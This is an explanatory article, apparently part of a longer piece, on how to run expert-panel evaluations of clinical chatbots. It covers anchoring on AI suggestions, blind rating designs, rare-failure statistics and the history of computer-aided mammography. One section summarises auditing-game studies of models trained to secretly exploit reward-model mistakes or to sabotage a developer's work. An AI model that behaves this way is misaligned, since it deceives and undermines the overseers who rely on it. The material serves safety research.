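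Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology tested whether the timing of an AI's suggestion affects radiologists' ratings. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's suggestions by one category. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that when the altered suggestion came first, the radiologists followed it in 36.1% of cases. When they had to rate the mammogram first, they changed a correct rating to match the altered suggestion in 33.9%. Rating first did little to reduce the AI's influence, although six radiologists are too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

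Both rates roughly halved when the radiologists had heatmaps showing which part of the image had influenced the AI. But they used the heatmaps only in the last of three phases, at least a month after the previous one, so some of the improvement could have come from familiarity with the images or the tool.

Evidence on whether experience protects readers is mixed. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), false AI marks on brain scans reduced the share of cases that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%. The share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%, but each group gave only 30 ratings per condition. Chen's experienced readers were not similarly protected.

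An anchor can also affect one of an expert's answers without affecting another. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) gave radiology residents wrong risk estimates for breast images. In 19.4% of the cases they still categorised correctly, the residents changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the wrong estimate. A study that collected only the categories would have missed these changes.

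### Labels suggested by a language model

Panels that rate text face the same problem when organisers try to save time by giving them a model's labels to check. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect with 410 crowdworkers. Five people labelled the themes in each of 200 quotes from community discussions about COVID-19, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Without suggestions, the workers' majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When other workers saw GPT-4's labels first, their majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the labels were displayed. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. The suggestions made workers more confident but not faster.

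Schroeder and colleagues then used the assisted labels as a reference standard for GPT-4 itself. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds, and is 1 for a perfect model. GPT-4's average score for the same output was 0.47 against the independent workers' labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. The independent workers also applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to only 4 quotes, while those who had seen suggestions applied it to 19.

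Psychiatrists may be harder to sway than crowdworkers doing a deliberately ambiguous task. But psychiatrists also judge ambiguous cases, and the mammography experiments give little reason to assume that expertise keeps raters from being swayed.

Seeing an answer first can also make raters less willing to say they are unsure. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7%. If clinicians react similarly, a panel that sees an LLM judge's verdict will rarely choose "unsure", and the developer will lose a useful sign that a case is difficult.

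Even when the right answer is a matter of fact, people miss some kinds of error far more often than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' emissions tables. They caught 82% of mistyped numbers but only 31% of errors that they could spot only by understanding the definitions. Everyone saw the AI's suggestions, so the study can't separate the effect of anchoring from that of difficulty. People with favourable attitudes to AI accepted more of the wrong figures. A panel of volunteers who like AI may therefore miss more mistakes in the labels they check.

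A model's hints can change which labels annotators choose without changing how often they agree with one another. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hate speech, measured agreement between annotators and found a kappa of 0.59 with hints and 0.57 without. It took this as evidence that the hints had a negligible influence, but the annotators could have agreed equally often on different labels. They had also already worked with the hints, so they may have continued to label as the model did when the hints were removed. Comparing their labels with the model's would have been more informative.

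### Rubrics, case order, model names and colleagues

If a model drafts the rubric, it influences the panel before the experts have read any answers. The most likely problem is an omission. Experts can delete a bad item, but they may not notice that the rubric has no item on whether the chatbot checked what medicines the user takes. Chen's readers became less likely to detect the cancers that the AI had failed to mark, and they looked at those images slightly less. It is safer to have the experts list important failures first and then compare their list with the model's draft.

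Case order matters because experts compare each answer with the ones before it and don't give all cases equal attention. Beck's participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each later one. Their later performance showed no clear effect of whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong, so early impressions of a tool don't always last. But if every clinician sees the cases in the same order, they will all be fresh or tired for the same answers. Giving each clinician a separate random order prevents this with almost no extra work.

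Seeing a model's name can lead experts to expect a certain quality. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the most direct recent evidence, found that LLM judges changed their scores for identical text when a label described it as their own work or another's. The direction of the change varied between criteria, so subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't correct it. Clinicians may react differently, but they too have opinions about well-known products, and hiding the name is easy.

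Experts may still recognise a model when its name is hidden, because models' answers differ in length, tone and formatting. For a small human check, *Judging the Judges* (2026) randomised the order of the pairs and the position of each answer separately for the two annotators, who could otherwise have learned that the formatted answer always came first. A developer can test its blinding by asking clinicians at the end to guess which model wrote each answer. If they guess right much more often than chance, the ratings may partly reflect the models' reputations.

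Colleagues can also anchor an expert's judgment. *Why we still miss breast cancers* describes radiologists who rely too heavily on an earlier report, their own or someone else's. In a panel discussion, a junior clinician may give way to a professor for reasons unrelated to the case. Experts should therefore submit their ratings before they talk, and researchers should calculate agreement from those ratings. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of how language models correct false statements, had two annotators label outputs before any discussion and based its agreement figures on those labels. The annotators also did not know which experimental group each output came from. Calibration sessions can anchor experts too, but they take place before the real cases and teach a standard that researchers can publish.

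### Measuring the pull of an anchor

Researchers can measure anchoring by randomly showing experts different scores for the same cases. The psychologists Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman proposed an index of this kind in 1995:

anchoring index = (mean rating with high anchor − mean rating with low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means the average ratings differed by as much as the anchors did. Suppose clinicians rate chatbot answers from 1 to 5. Half see an "AI quality score" of 2 beside each answer, and the other half see a score of 4 beside the same answers. If their average ratings are 3.0 and 3.8, the index is (3.8 − 3.0) / (4 − 2) = 0.4.

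If each rating is a weighted average of the clinician's own view and the score on the screen, the clinicians would average about 3.7 without seeing a score. A developer that displayed a 5 beside every answer would raise the average to 4.2 without improving the chatbot.

A related measure, the *weight of advice*, divides the change in one expert's estimate by the distance between that expert's first estimate and the advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used this approach with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In their statistical model, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first estimate. In about 7% of consultations, an expert replaced a correct assessment with the AI's wrong one.

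Weight of advice can overstate the AI's influence when time passes between the estimates. Suppose an expert's estimates for one image vary around 50%, and the AI's estimate is also 50%. If the expert says 60% the first time, the best prediction for a second estimate is 50%, even without advice. A second estimate of 50% would give a weight of advice of 1, as if the expert had adopted the AI's answer completely. Rosbach and colleagues had only one unaided estimate of each image from each expert, so they can't tell how much of the movement was ordinary inconsistency. Randomly assigned anchors avoid the problem, because inconsistency affects both groups equally.

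Anchoring does the most damage when agreement with experts is itself the evidence that a model is good. Suppose clinicians working alone would agree with an LLM judge on 70% of answers. The developer then displays the judge's label, and the clinicians copy it 30% of the time without thinking. In the remaining 70% of cases, they judge for themselves and agree at their usual rate. Measured agreement is:

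0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.79

The judge now appears to agree with experts 79% of the time, up from 70%. If the only labels are "safe" and "unsafe" and each applies to half of the answers, kappa rises from 0.40 to 0.58.

The clinicians will also seem to agree more with one another. If their own disagreements with the judge are independent of each other, two clinicians would agree on 58% of answers without seeing the judge's labels and on 67% after copying some of them. A majority vote doesn't remove the effect. The majority of three clinicians would match the judge on 78% of answers without visible labels and 89% with them.

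The 79% alone can't show how often the clinicians would have agreed independently. The same result would occur if they independently agreed on 79% of answers and never copied, or if they independently agreed on 58% and copied half the time. Experts probably copy most when they are unsure, which inflates agreement further because those are the cases where they would have disagreed most often.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how often radiologists copied the suggestions in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. If the two sets of mammograms were equally hard, and radiologists either copied the suggestion or ignored it, the gap between the columns is the share of suggestions they copied, about 60% for inexperienced radiologists, 57% for moderately experienced ones and 37% for the most experienced. These estimates are too high if the right suggestions helped radiologists see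 something they had missed.

### Learning or deference

An expert may have good reason to change a rating after seeing an AI answer. The answer might point to a sentence the expert overlooked or a drug interaction they had forgotten, and in that case it would be odd to prefer the earlier rating. Rosbach and colleagues note that weighting advice at about one half is generally rational if the advice is sound and independent.

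AI support often improves accuracy. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, they gave the same diagnosis about 30% of the time. Among radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, between 63% and 80% of diagnoses matched the top item when it was wrong. Some of these matches would have occurred without GPT-4, but the large difference suggests that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists reject bad advice.

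Asking experts why they changed their minds gives only a partial answer, because people don't always know what influenced them, and it is more flattering to say they noticed something new than to say they deferred. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents who changed a category gave a fairly even mix of reasons. Sometimes the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked, sometimes they trusted it more than themselves, and in other cases the reason was unclear. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI.

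An experiment can separate learning from deference by randomly giving experts a correct AI answer, an incorrect one or none. The table compares two imaginary groups that both get 70% of cases right without an AI answer.

| Group | No AI answer | Correct AI answer | Incorrect AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the AI 30% of the time without checking | 70% | 79% | 49% |
| Uses the AI answer as a reason to look again | 70% | 85% | 68% |

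The copiers gain 9 points from correct answers and lose 21 from incorrect ones. The loss is larger because they were already right in most cases. The second group gains more and loses little because its members can tell good advice from bad.

Average accuracy doesn't reveal the difference. If the AI is right 90% of the time, even the copiers improve from 70% to 76%. A developer could truthfully report that its tool makes experts more accurate, even though their accuracy drops from 70% to 49% when the tool is wrong.

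Many experiments include only some of the three conditions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared 22 doctors who received ordinary ChatGPT-4o advice with 22 whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%, although all the doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. No group worked without advice, so the trial can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals that also measured accuracy without advice and found that wrong advice lowered it.

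Other studies compare each person's answers before and after seeing AI feedback. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), accuracy in reading X-rays rose by 13.4 points after correct feedback and fell by 4.8 after incorrect feedback. This looks more like the second group in the table than the first. But if the AI's mistakes were on the hardest images, accuracy may have fallen less because participants were already wrong about many of them. Randomly assigning correct and incorrect feedback to the same images rules out this explanation.

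Questions without a verified answer, such as how warm a reply is, need a different test. Researchers can randomly show some experts a high AI score and others a low one, without giving reasons. If ratings move equally towards both scores, the experts are deferring. Researchers can also show the AI's reasons without its verdict, and ask anyone who changes a rating to point to the passage that persuaded them. A second expert can then check whether the passage supports the change.

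### Choosing a design

Four designs deal with these problems in different ways, and a study can combine them.

| Design | What the experts do | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind first rating | Rate each case before seeing any other opinion, and the study uses that rating | AI output and colleagues influencing the result | More expert time, and experts may miss facts the AI would have pointed out |
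| Sequential reading | Rate blind, see the AI output, then rate again | Loss of the original opinion | The second rating is still open to anchoring, and may improve simply because it is a second look |
| Crossover with washout | Rate every case with and without AI, weeks apart, with half the experts starting each way | Memory of the first reading, and practice favouring one condition | Twice the ratings, more dropouts and some drift in experts' standards |
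| Independent adjudication | New experts who have seen neither the AI output nor the earlier ratings decide the answer | The model influencing its own reference standard | More specialists, who may be scarce |

Blind rating is the simplest protection, and its main drawback is that it takes longer. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), a study of automated text labelling, had two people label emotions in short texts with and without a model's labels on display. Blind labelling took about 50% longer, and agreement was only slightly lower, so the researchers went back to showing the labels. If checking a labelled chatbot answer takes four minutes, five clinicians checking 200 answers each need about 67 hours in total, or 100 hours if they rate blind. The extra 33 hours are usually justified in a study meant to provide independent evidence of safety, because ratings made with the labels on display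 aren't independent.

Sequential reading adds little work to a blind rating and shows which ratings changed. But the second rating benefits from extra time as well as from the AI. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026), 42 doctors diagnosed the same 40 cases without and then with help from a language model, all on the same day. They couldn't consult books or websites in between, which ruled out outside reading as an explanation for any improvement, but not the benefit of thinking about a case twice. The researchers could have measured that benefit by having a comparison group take a second look without AI.

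A *washout period* is the time left between two readings of the same case so that the expert forgets the first. In the imaging studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, it mostly ran from a week to six months. A crossover study also needs to vary which condition comes first. Chen's readers had six weeks between rounds, but all of them worked alone first, so the washout didn't separate the effect of AI from the effect of practice. Chatbot conversations may need longer gaps than scans, because a clinician could remember an unusual suicide note for months. If so, splitting similar cases between the two conditions is better than showing anyone the same conversation twice.

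Adjudicators should receive some undisputed cases mixed in with the disputed ones, or they will know that every case is controversial. Adjudicators and the model should also judge each case without seeing the other's answers, because a language model can anchor on an expert. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case independently of the clinician. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses still appeared in the model's list 48% of the time when the clinician had answered first, compared with 3% when the model had. An LLM judge that sees a panel's ratings before giving its own may likewise agree with the experts because it anchored on their ratings.

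For most chatbot panels, it is enough for experts to rate the answers blind, with model names hidden and a separate random order for each expert. They don't need an LLM judge's verdict to decide whether an answer is dangerous. If the developer wants to know whether the verdict would help the experts, it can show them the verdict afterwards, ask them to rate again, and report both sets of ratings, but only the first set can count as independent evidence about the model.

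## Finding rare failures

Even a panel that rates every answer blind will miss a failure that none of its cases trigger. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one of every thousand conversations about self-harm. If experts rate 300 of those conversations, chosen at random, there is a 74% chance that they will see no dangerous answers. A clean result therefore limits how high the failure rate could plausibly be, but doesn't show that it is zero.

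### The rule of three

If each case has the same probability p of failure and the cases are independent, the chance that all n cases pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and the bound is:

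p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were then reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. They advised using it for samples of more than 30.

| Cases, all rated clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of a clean result if 1 in 1,000 cases fails | Chance of a clean result if 1 in 100,000 cases fails |
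|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 74% | 99.7% |
| 1,800 | 0.17% | 17% | 98% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | Almost zero | 5% |

OpenAI's clinicians reviewed about 1,800 responses. Even if all the responses had come from one model and none had been undesirable, the failure rate could still have been as high as 1 in 600. To lower that limit to 1 in 100,000, experts would need to rate about 300,000 cases, which would take 30,000 hours at six minutes each.

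Drug companies use the same rule when a feared side effect hasn't appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. The bound for a subgroup is looser because it rests on fewer cases. If 300 clean cases cover ten topics equally, each topic has only 30, so the bound for each is about 10%, compared with about 1% for the whole set.

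Treating the bound as an estimate can mislead. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses an X-ray contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. Doctors give a new agent to 167 patients, and none has the reaction. The rule of three puts the new agent's risk at up to 1.8%, twelve times the old one's, though nothing suggests that the new agent is more dangerous. Winkler and colleagues instead start from a prior belief that the two agents' risks are probably similar and update it with the results from the 167 patients. They expect a risk of 0.022%, with a 95% probability that it is below 0.11%.

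A developer could likewise start from the failure rate of its chatbot's previous version. That is reasonable for a small update, but an update can introduce a failure the old version never had, and a regulator may not share the developer's confidence. Even with priors meant to be neutral, Winkler and colleagues got upper limits ranging from almost zero to 1.8%. A safety claim should therefore include the rule-of-three bound and separately report any estimate based on a prior, so that readers can see how much the prior contributed.

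### Experts who miss failures

The calculation so far assumes that experts notice every failure they see. If they recognise only a fraction s, the probability that a case produces a recorded failure is ps instead of p, and the bound becomes:

p ≈ 3/(ns)

If experts notice only half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles. For this reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends checking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before accepting its finding of no harm.

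Researchers can measure s by planting known failures among the cases. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe did this in a working hospital for *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal screening work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of all the scans showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read just those 100 scans in one session, so half the scans showed cancer, and they missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

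The two readings also differed in setting, so the rarity of cancer may not explain the whole gap. But laboratory experiments show the same pattern. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes one in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the trials, 16% when they appeared in a tenth and 30% when they appeared in a hundredth.

Experts who check AI output can miss many of its errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos and caught 44% of the planted errors. They caught 29% of ratings off by two points and 55% of those off by four. They also rarely changed their own ratings, even when they disagreed with the AI, so a study that records only final ratings can miss problems that its experts noticed.

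Doctors did no better with messages to patients. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians edited 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians didn't adequately correct the errors, which puts s at 25–35%. Some may have noticed an error and left it uncorrected.

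| Task | Share of failures caught (s) | Upper bound after 300 clean ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Reading mammograms, half with cancer | 88% | 1.1% |
| Reading mammograms, about 1% with cancer | 70% | 1.4% |
| Checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos | 44% | 2.3% |
| Editing AI-drafted messages to patients | 25–35% | 2.9–4.0% |

The developer should not borrow these values for a panel of psychiatrists, whose task is different. It should plant known failures in its own study, and at a low rate, because experts who expect many failures will probably be more alert than they would be when rating a random sample of ordinary conversations. It also needs to plant enough failures to estimate s precisely. If the panel catches 14 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for s runs from 46% to 88%, and the bound after 300 clean ratings could be anywhere from 1.1% to 2.2%.

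A majority vote can even lower s. If three experts each independently catch 44% of failures, at least one of them will object to 82% of failures, but a majority will object to only 41%. Counting every objection, however, also flags more good answers. If each expert objects to 10% of good answers, at least one of the three will object to 27% of them.

### Prompts that resemble one another

Testers often write a few scenarios and then vary the wording. Ten scenarios in 30 versions each make 300 prompts, but a chatbot that handles one version of a scenario well will probably handle the other 29 well too. If the wording made no difference at all, the panel would have tested only ten cases, and the upper bound on the failure rate after finding no failures would be 26% instead of 1% (using the exact formula, because 3/n is too rough for such a small sample). If the correlation between versions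 of the same scenario were 0.5, the design effect would be 15.5. The 300 prompts would then be equivalent to about 19 independent ones, for a bound of roughly 15%.

Strong clustering does occur in practice. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of five language models on orthodontic questions, found that answers to the same question were very similar in whether they contained a clinically important error. Almost all such errors were in answers to questions with a made-up premise, though the audit's coding rules partly explain this. A panel that rated a thousand answers to questions with true premises might have found almost nothing wrong.

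In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found even narrower clusters of failures when they varied the names and numbers in school maths problems. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Someone who tested thousands of versions with other fractions would have missed most of the failures. A panel with time for 300 ratings therefore learns more from 300 different situations than from many versions of a few.

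### Random sampling and directed search

The rule of three also assumes that the cases are a random sample from some population, such as all of last month's conversations about self-harm, and the result applies to that population. In a *directed search*, experts instead use what they know to look for failures. A psychiatrist might suspect that a chatbot handles sudden delusions well but goes along with ones that develop slowly, and test the slow ones first.

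Directed search finds failures much faster than random sampling. If a chatbot fails in 1 of 10,000 ordinary conversations but in 1 of 20 of the kind the psychiatrist has in mind, she will need about 20 attempts on average to find a failure, compared with 10,000 for random sampling. But her results don't show how common the failure is in real use. If she finds 15 failures with 300 prompts, the 5% rate depends on which prompts she chose. If she finds none, she still can't claim a failure rate below 1% in real use, because her prompts weren't a random sample of real conversations.

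Developers can get some of the speed of a directed search and still estimate the failure rate if they know how likely each case was to be selected. A purely random sample can miss rare cases entirely. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so 1,800 random messages would probably include none. Suppose instead that software flags 2,000 of a million conversations as possible emergencies, and the panel rates 400 random conversations from the flagged group and 400 from the rest. Each rated conversation from the flagged group represents 5 conversations, and each of the others represents 2,495. If the panel finds 40 failures among the 400 flagged conversations it rates and none among the others, the estimate is 40 × 5 = 200 failures in a million conversations, or 0.02%.

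That estimate is unbiased but very uncertain. By the rule of three, the 400 clean ratings from the unflagged group only put an upper limit of 0.75% on its failure rate, so the group could contain almost 7,500 more failures. A single failure among those ratings would have raised the estimate from 200 to 2,695. To make the estimate more precise, the panel should spend more of its time on conversations the software did not flag.

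The general formula weights each case by how much more or less likely it was to appear in the test than in real use:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ fᵢ P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

Here fᵢ is 1 if case xᵢ fails and 0 if it passes, P is the case's probability in real use, and Q is its probability in the test. A failure ten times as likely to appear in the test as in real use counts as a tenth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased only if every case that could fail had some chance of being selected.

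Kim and colleagues used this method to focus on the numbers that caused failures, while still drawing some cases from the original distribution. In the best case, they needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling would for an equally precise estimate. They calculate that uniform sampling would need 10 million runs to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error a tenth that size. The rule of three requires only 300,000 runs because it rules out higher rates without measuring the true one. Unlike a clinical panel, Kim and colleagues had a complete list of possible inputs with known probabilities, and software could check the answers.

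Other researchers apply similar weights to a model's possible answers instead of its inputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a deliberately unsafe version of a model, then reweights the results to estimate how often the original would give a harmful answer. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a few enormous weights can ruin the estimate if the altered version seldom produces some kinds of failure. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unaltered and devote more of their sampling to half-written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. Methods that search for inputs can fail without any sign of error. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), one such method's estimate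 drops to zero when it finds no input that triggers a very rare failure.

Hand-picked prompts can't be weighted this way. Nobody knows the probability that a psychiatrist would think of a particular prompt, and many things real users write would never occur to her. She can still help measure a rate by describing the kind of conversation in which the chatbot fails. The developer can then count how often such conversations occur in real use and give the panel a random sample of them.

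Another option is to forecast rare failures from near misses. A prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one if someone sends it a thousand times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) calculated the probability p of a harmful answer for each prompt and converted it to a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the riskiest prompts, the score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts tested, so they fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value.

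A factor of ten is a wide margin, and 34% of the forecasts for the single riskiest prompt were too low. The method also assumes that future prompts will come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Even so, it uses information that is lost in a panel's yes-or-no verdicts, which count an answer as clean whether it had a 1% chance of turning harmful or almost none.

### Searching for a hidden objective

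Directed search is hardest when a model has learned to conceal the problem. Researchers can test how well a search works by training a problem into a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. This test, called an *auditing game*, measures s, the probability that a search finds a problem that is present, much as adding scans with known cancers to radiologists' caseloads measures how often they detect cancer.

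Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early auditing experiment for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the automated graders used in training, even by exploiting the graders' mistakes. They also trained it to keep this objective secret. Four teams then investigated the model. Three could examine its internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

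Three successes in four attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 99% for the success rate of similar teams. The result can't establish that the three teams succeeded because they had more access. If access had no effect and one of the four teams failed, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with less access. Because every team studied the same model, the experiment also provides little evidence about how they would have done with a different hidden objective.

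Repeating the game with more people is difficult. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, calls it nearly impossible to recruit enough expert auditors for meaningful statistics, and people can't replay a game once they know the answer. Automated auditors can start afresh as often as needed. Anthropic's auditor solved the game from the Marks experiment in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the company pooled the findings of many runs. These figures may be too high, because Anthropic had used the same game to develop the auditor. A second agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours in other models, but a person had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced.

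*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) expanded the test to 56 models with 14 planted behaviours. An automated auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, with ten guesses allowed per investigation. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat access and 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used another model to generate varied prompts. That tool's advantage largely disappeared on the models with the most resistant training.

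Each set of tools was tested in 896 investigations, but a different selection of 14 behaviours could easily have produced different averages, because success depended heavily on the behaviour. With ordinary chat access, the auditor identified one behaviour in 60 of 64 investigations and another in only 17. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026, so a current model might do better.

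In early 2026, a human reviewer could still catch failures that an automated auditor's summaries missed. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a researcher two hours and an automated auditor's reports on five models, three of which the team had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. The researcher classified all five correctly, while the auditor alone exposed only one saboteur. The auditor had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but its overall summaries left them out, and its average scores hid them among thousands of other conversations. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores. Because averages can hide rare failures, a panel that reports only its mean rating can also hide its most important case.

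These saboteurs did not try to hide, and catching three out of three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29%. An audit that finds nothing is still some evidence of safety. If a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden problem, and an audit would find that problem 58% of the time with no false alarms, a clean audit lowers the chance to about 4.5%. This assumes real problems are as easy to find as planted ones, which nobody has shown.

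### What one failure can prove

One confirmed failure refutes the claim that a model never behaves in a certain way, even after many clean ratings. Clean ratings can only put an upper bound on the failure rate in the population from which the cases were drawn. Confirming a failure should include recording the exact conversation and having a second expert judge it without seeing the first expert's verdict.

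If a panel finds no failures in 1,800 random conversations and a user later reports one, the failure rate may still be below the panel's upper limit of 0.17%. But once the developer changes the model to fix the problem, those 1,800 ratings describe an old version. Retesting the reported prompt shows only whether the model still fails on that prompt. To claim a failure rate below 1% for the new version, the developer needs experts to rate about 300 new random conversations and find no failures, and more conversations if the experts miss some failures.

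## From test conditions to real use

Even a large, blind, well-chosen panel can predict real use badly, because people and models may behave differently outside a study. Radiologists learned this from *computer-aided detection* (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for them to check. CAD did well in tests, and American clinics began to adopt it before any large study had measured its effect in ordinary practice.

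### Computer-aided detection in mammography

In June 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved ImageChecker, a CAD system that marked a mammogram after the radiologist had read it once unaided. The FDA (1998) based its decision on the manufacturer's studies of more than 40,000 mammograms, and said the system raised radiologists' detection rate from about 80 in 100 cancers to almost 88. The agency estimated that radiologists had simply overlooked about half of the 20 they missed. Detecting eight more would therefore mean finding about four fifths of the overlooked cancers.

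Much of the early evidence on computer-aided detection (CAD) came from cancers that radiologists had already missed. In *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection* (2003), three radiologists reviewed 377 mammograms that others had read as normal or benign 9 to 24 months before the women's cancers were diagnosed. In 177 of them, the reviewers wanted to follow up an area that matched the later cancer. Researchers can count how many of these areas CAD marks, but a mark helps only if a busy radiologist takes it seriously and recalls the woman.

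Other studies did test radiologists. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 *interval cancers*, which are found between screening rounds. The radiologists identified 42.1% of the cancers with CAD and 32.2% without it, but they also recalled more of the healthy cases with CAD (23.9%) than without it (16.9%). The consultancy Innolitics describes a similar drawback in the approval file for another system, where ten radiologists recalled 18.1% of cases with CAD and 15.1% without.

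Joshua Fenton and colleagues then studied CAD in ordinary practice. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) reports that they analysed 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities. Seven facilities adopted CAD during the study, and their recalls then rose by 32% and their biopsies by 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, which could easily have been chance. Only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer, and the confidence interval for the 84.0% ran from 77.3% to 89.4%. The study gave good evidence of extra false alarms but could not rule out the gain the FDA had reported. Fenton's team estimated that a study with high statistical power to measure sensitivity would need about 750,000 mammograms.

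Lehman, Wellman and colleagues came close to that number in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015). They compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it, by 271 radiologists. CAD improved none of their measures, even when they left out each radiologist's first year of using it.

| Evidence | Cancers caught without CAD | Cancers caught with CAD | False alarms without CAD | False alarms with CAD |
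|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's studies, as reported by the FDA | About 80% | Almost 88% | – | – |
| Test set read by 19 radiologists | 32.2% | 42.1% | 16.9% | 23.9% |
| Fenton's seven facilities, before and after adoption | 80.4% | 84.0% | 9.8% | 12.8% |
| Lehman and colleagues | 87.3% | 85.3% | 8.6% | 8.4% |

By 2008, radiologists were using CAD for 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. Lehman and colleagues put CAD's total cost at more than $400 million a year.

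### Why tests and practice diverged

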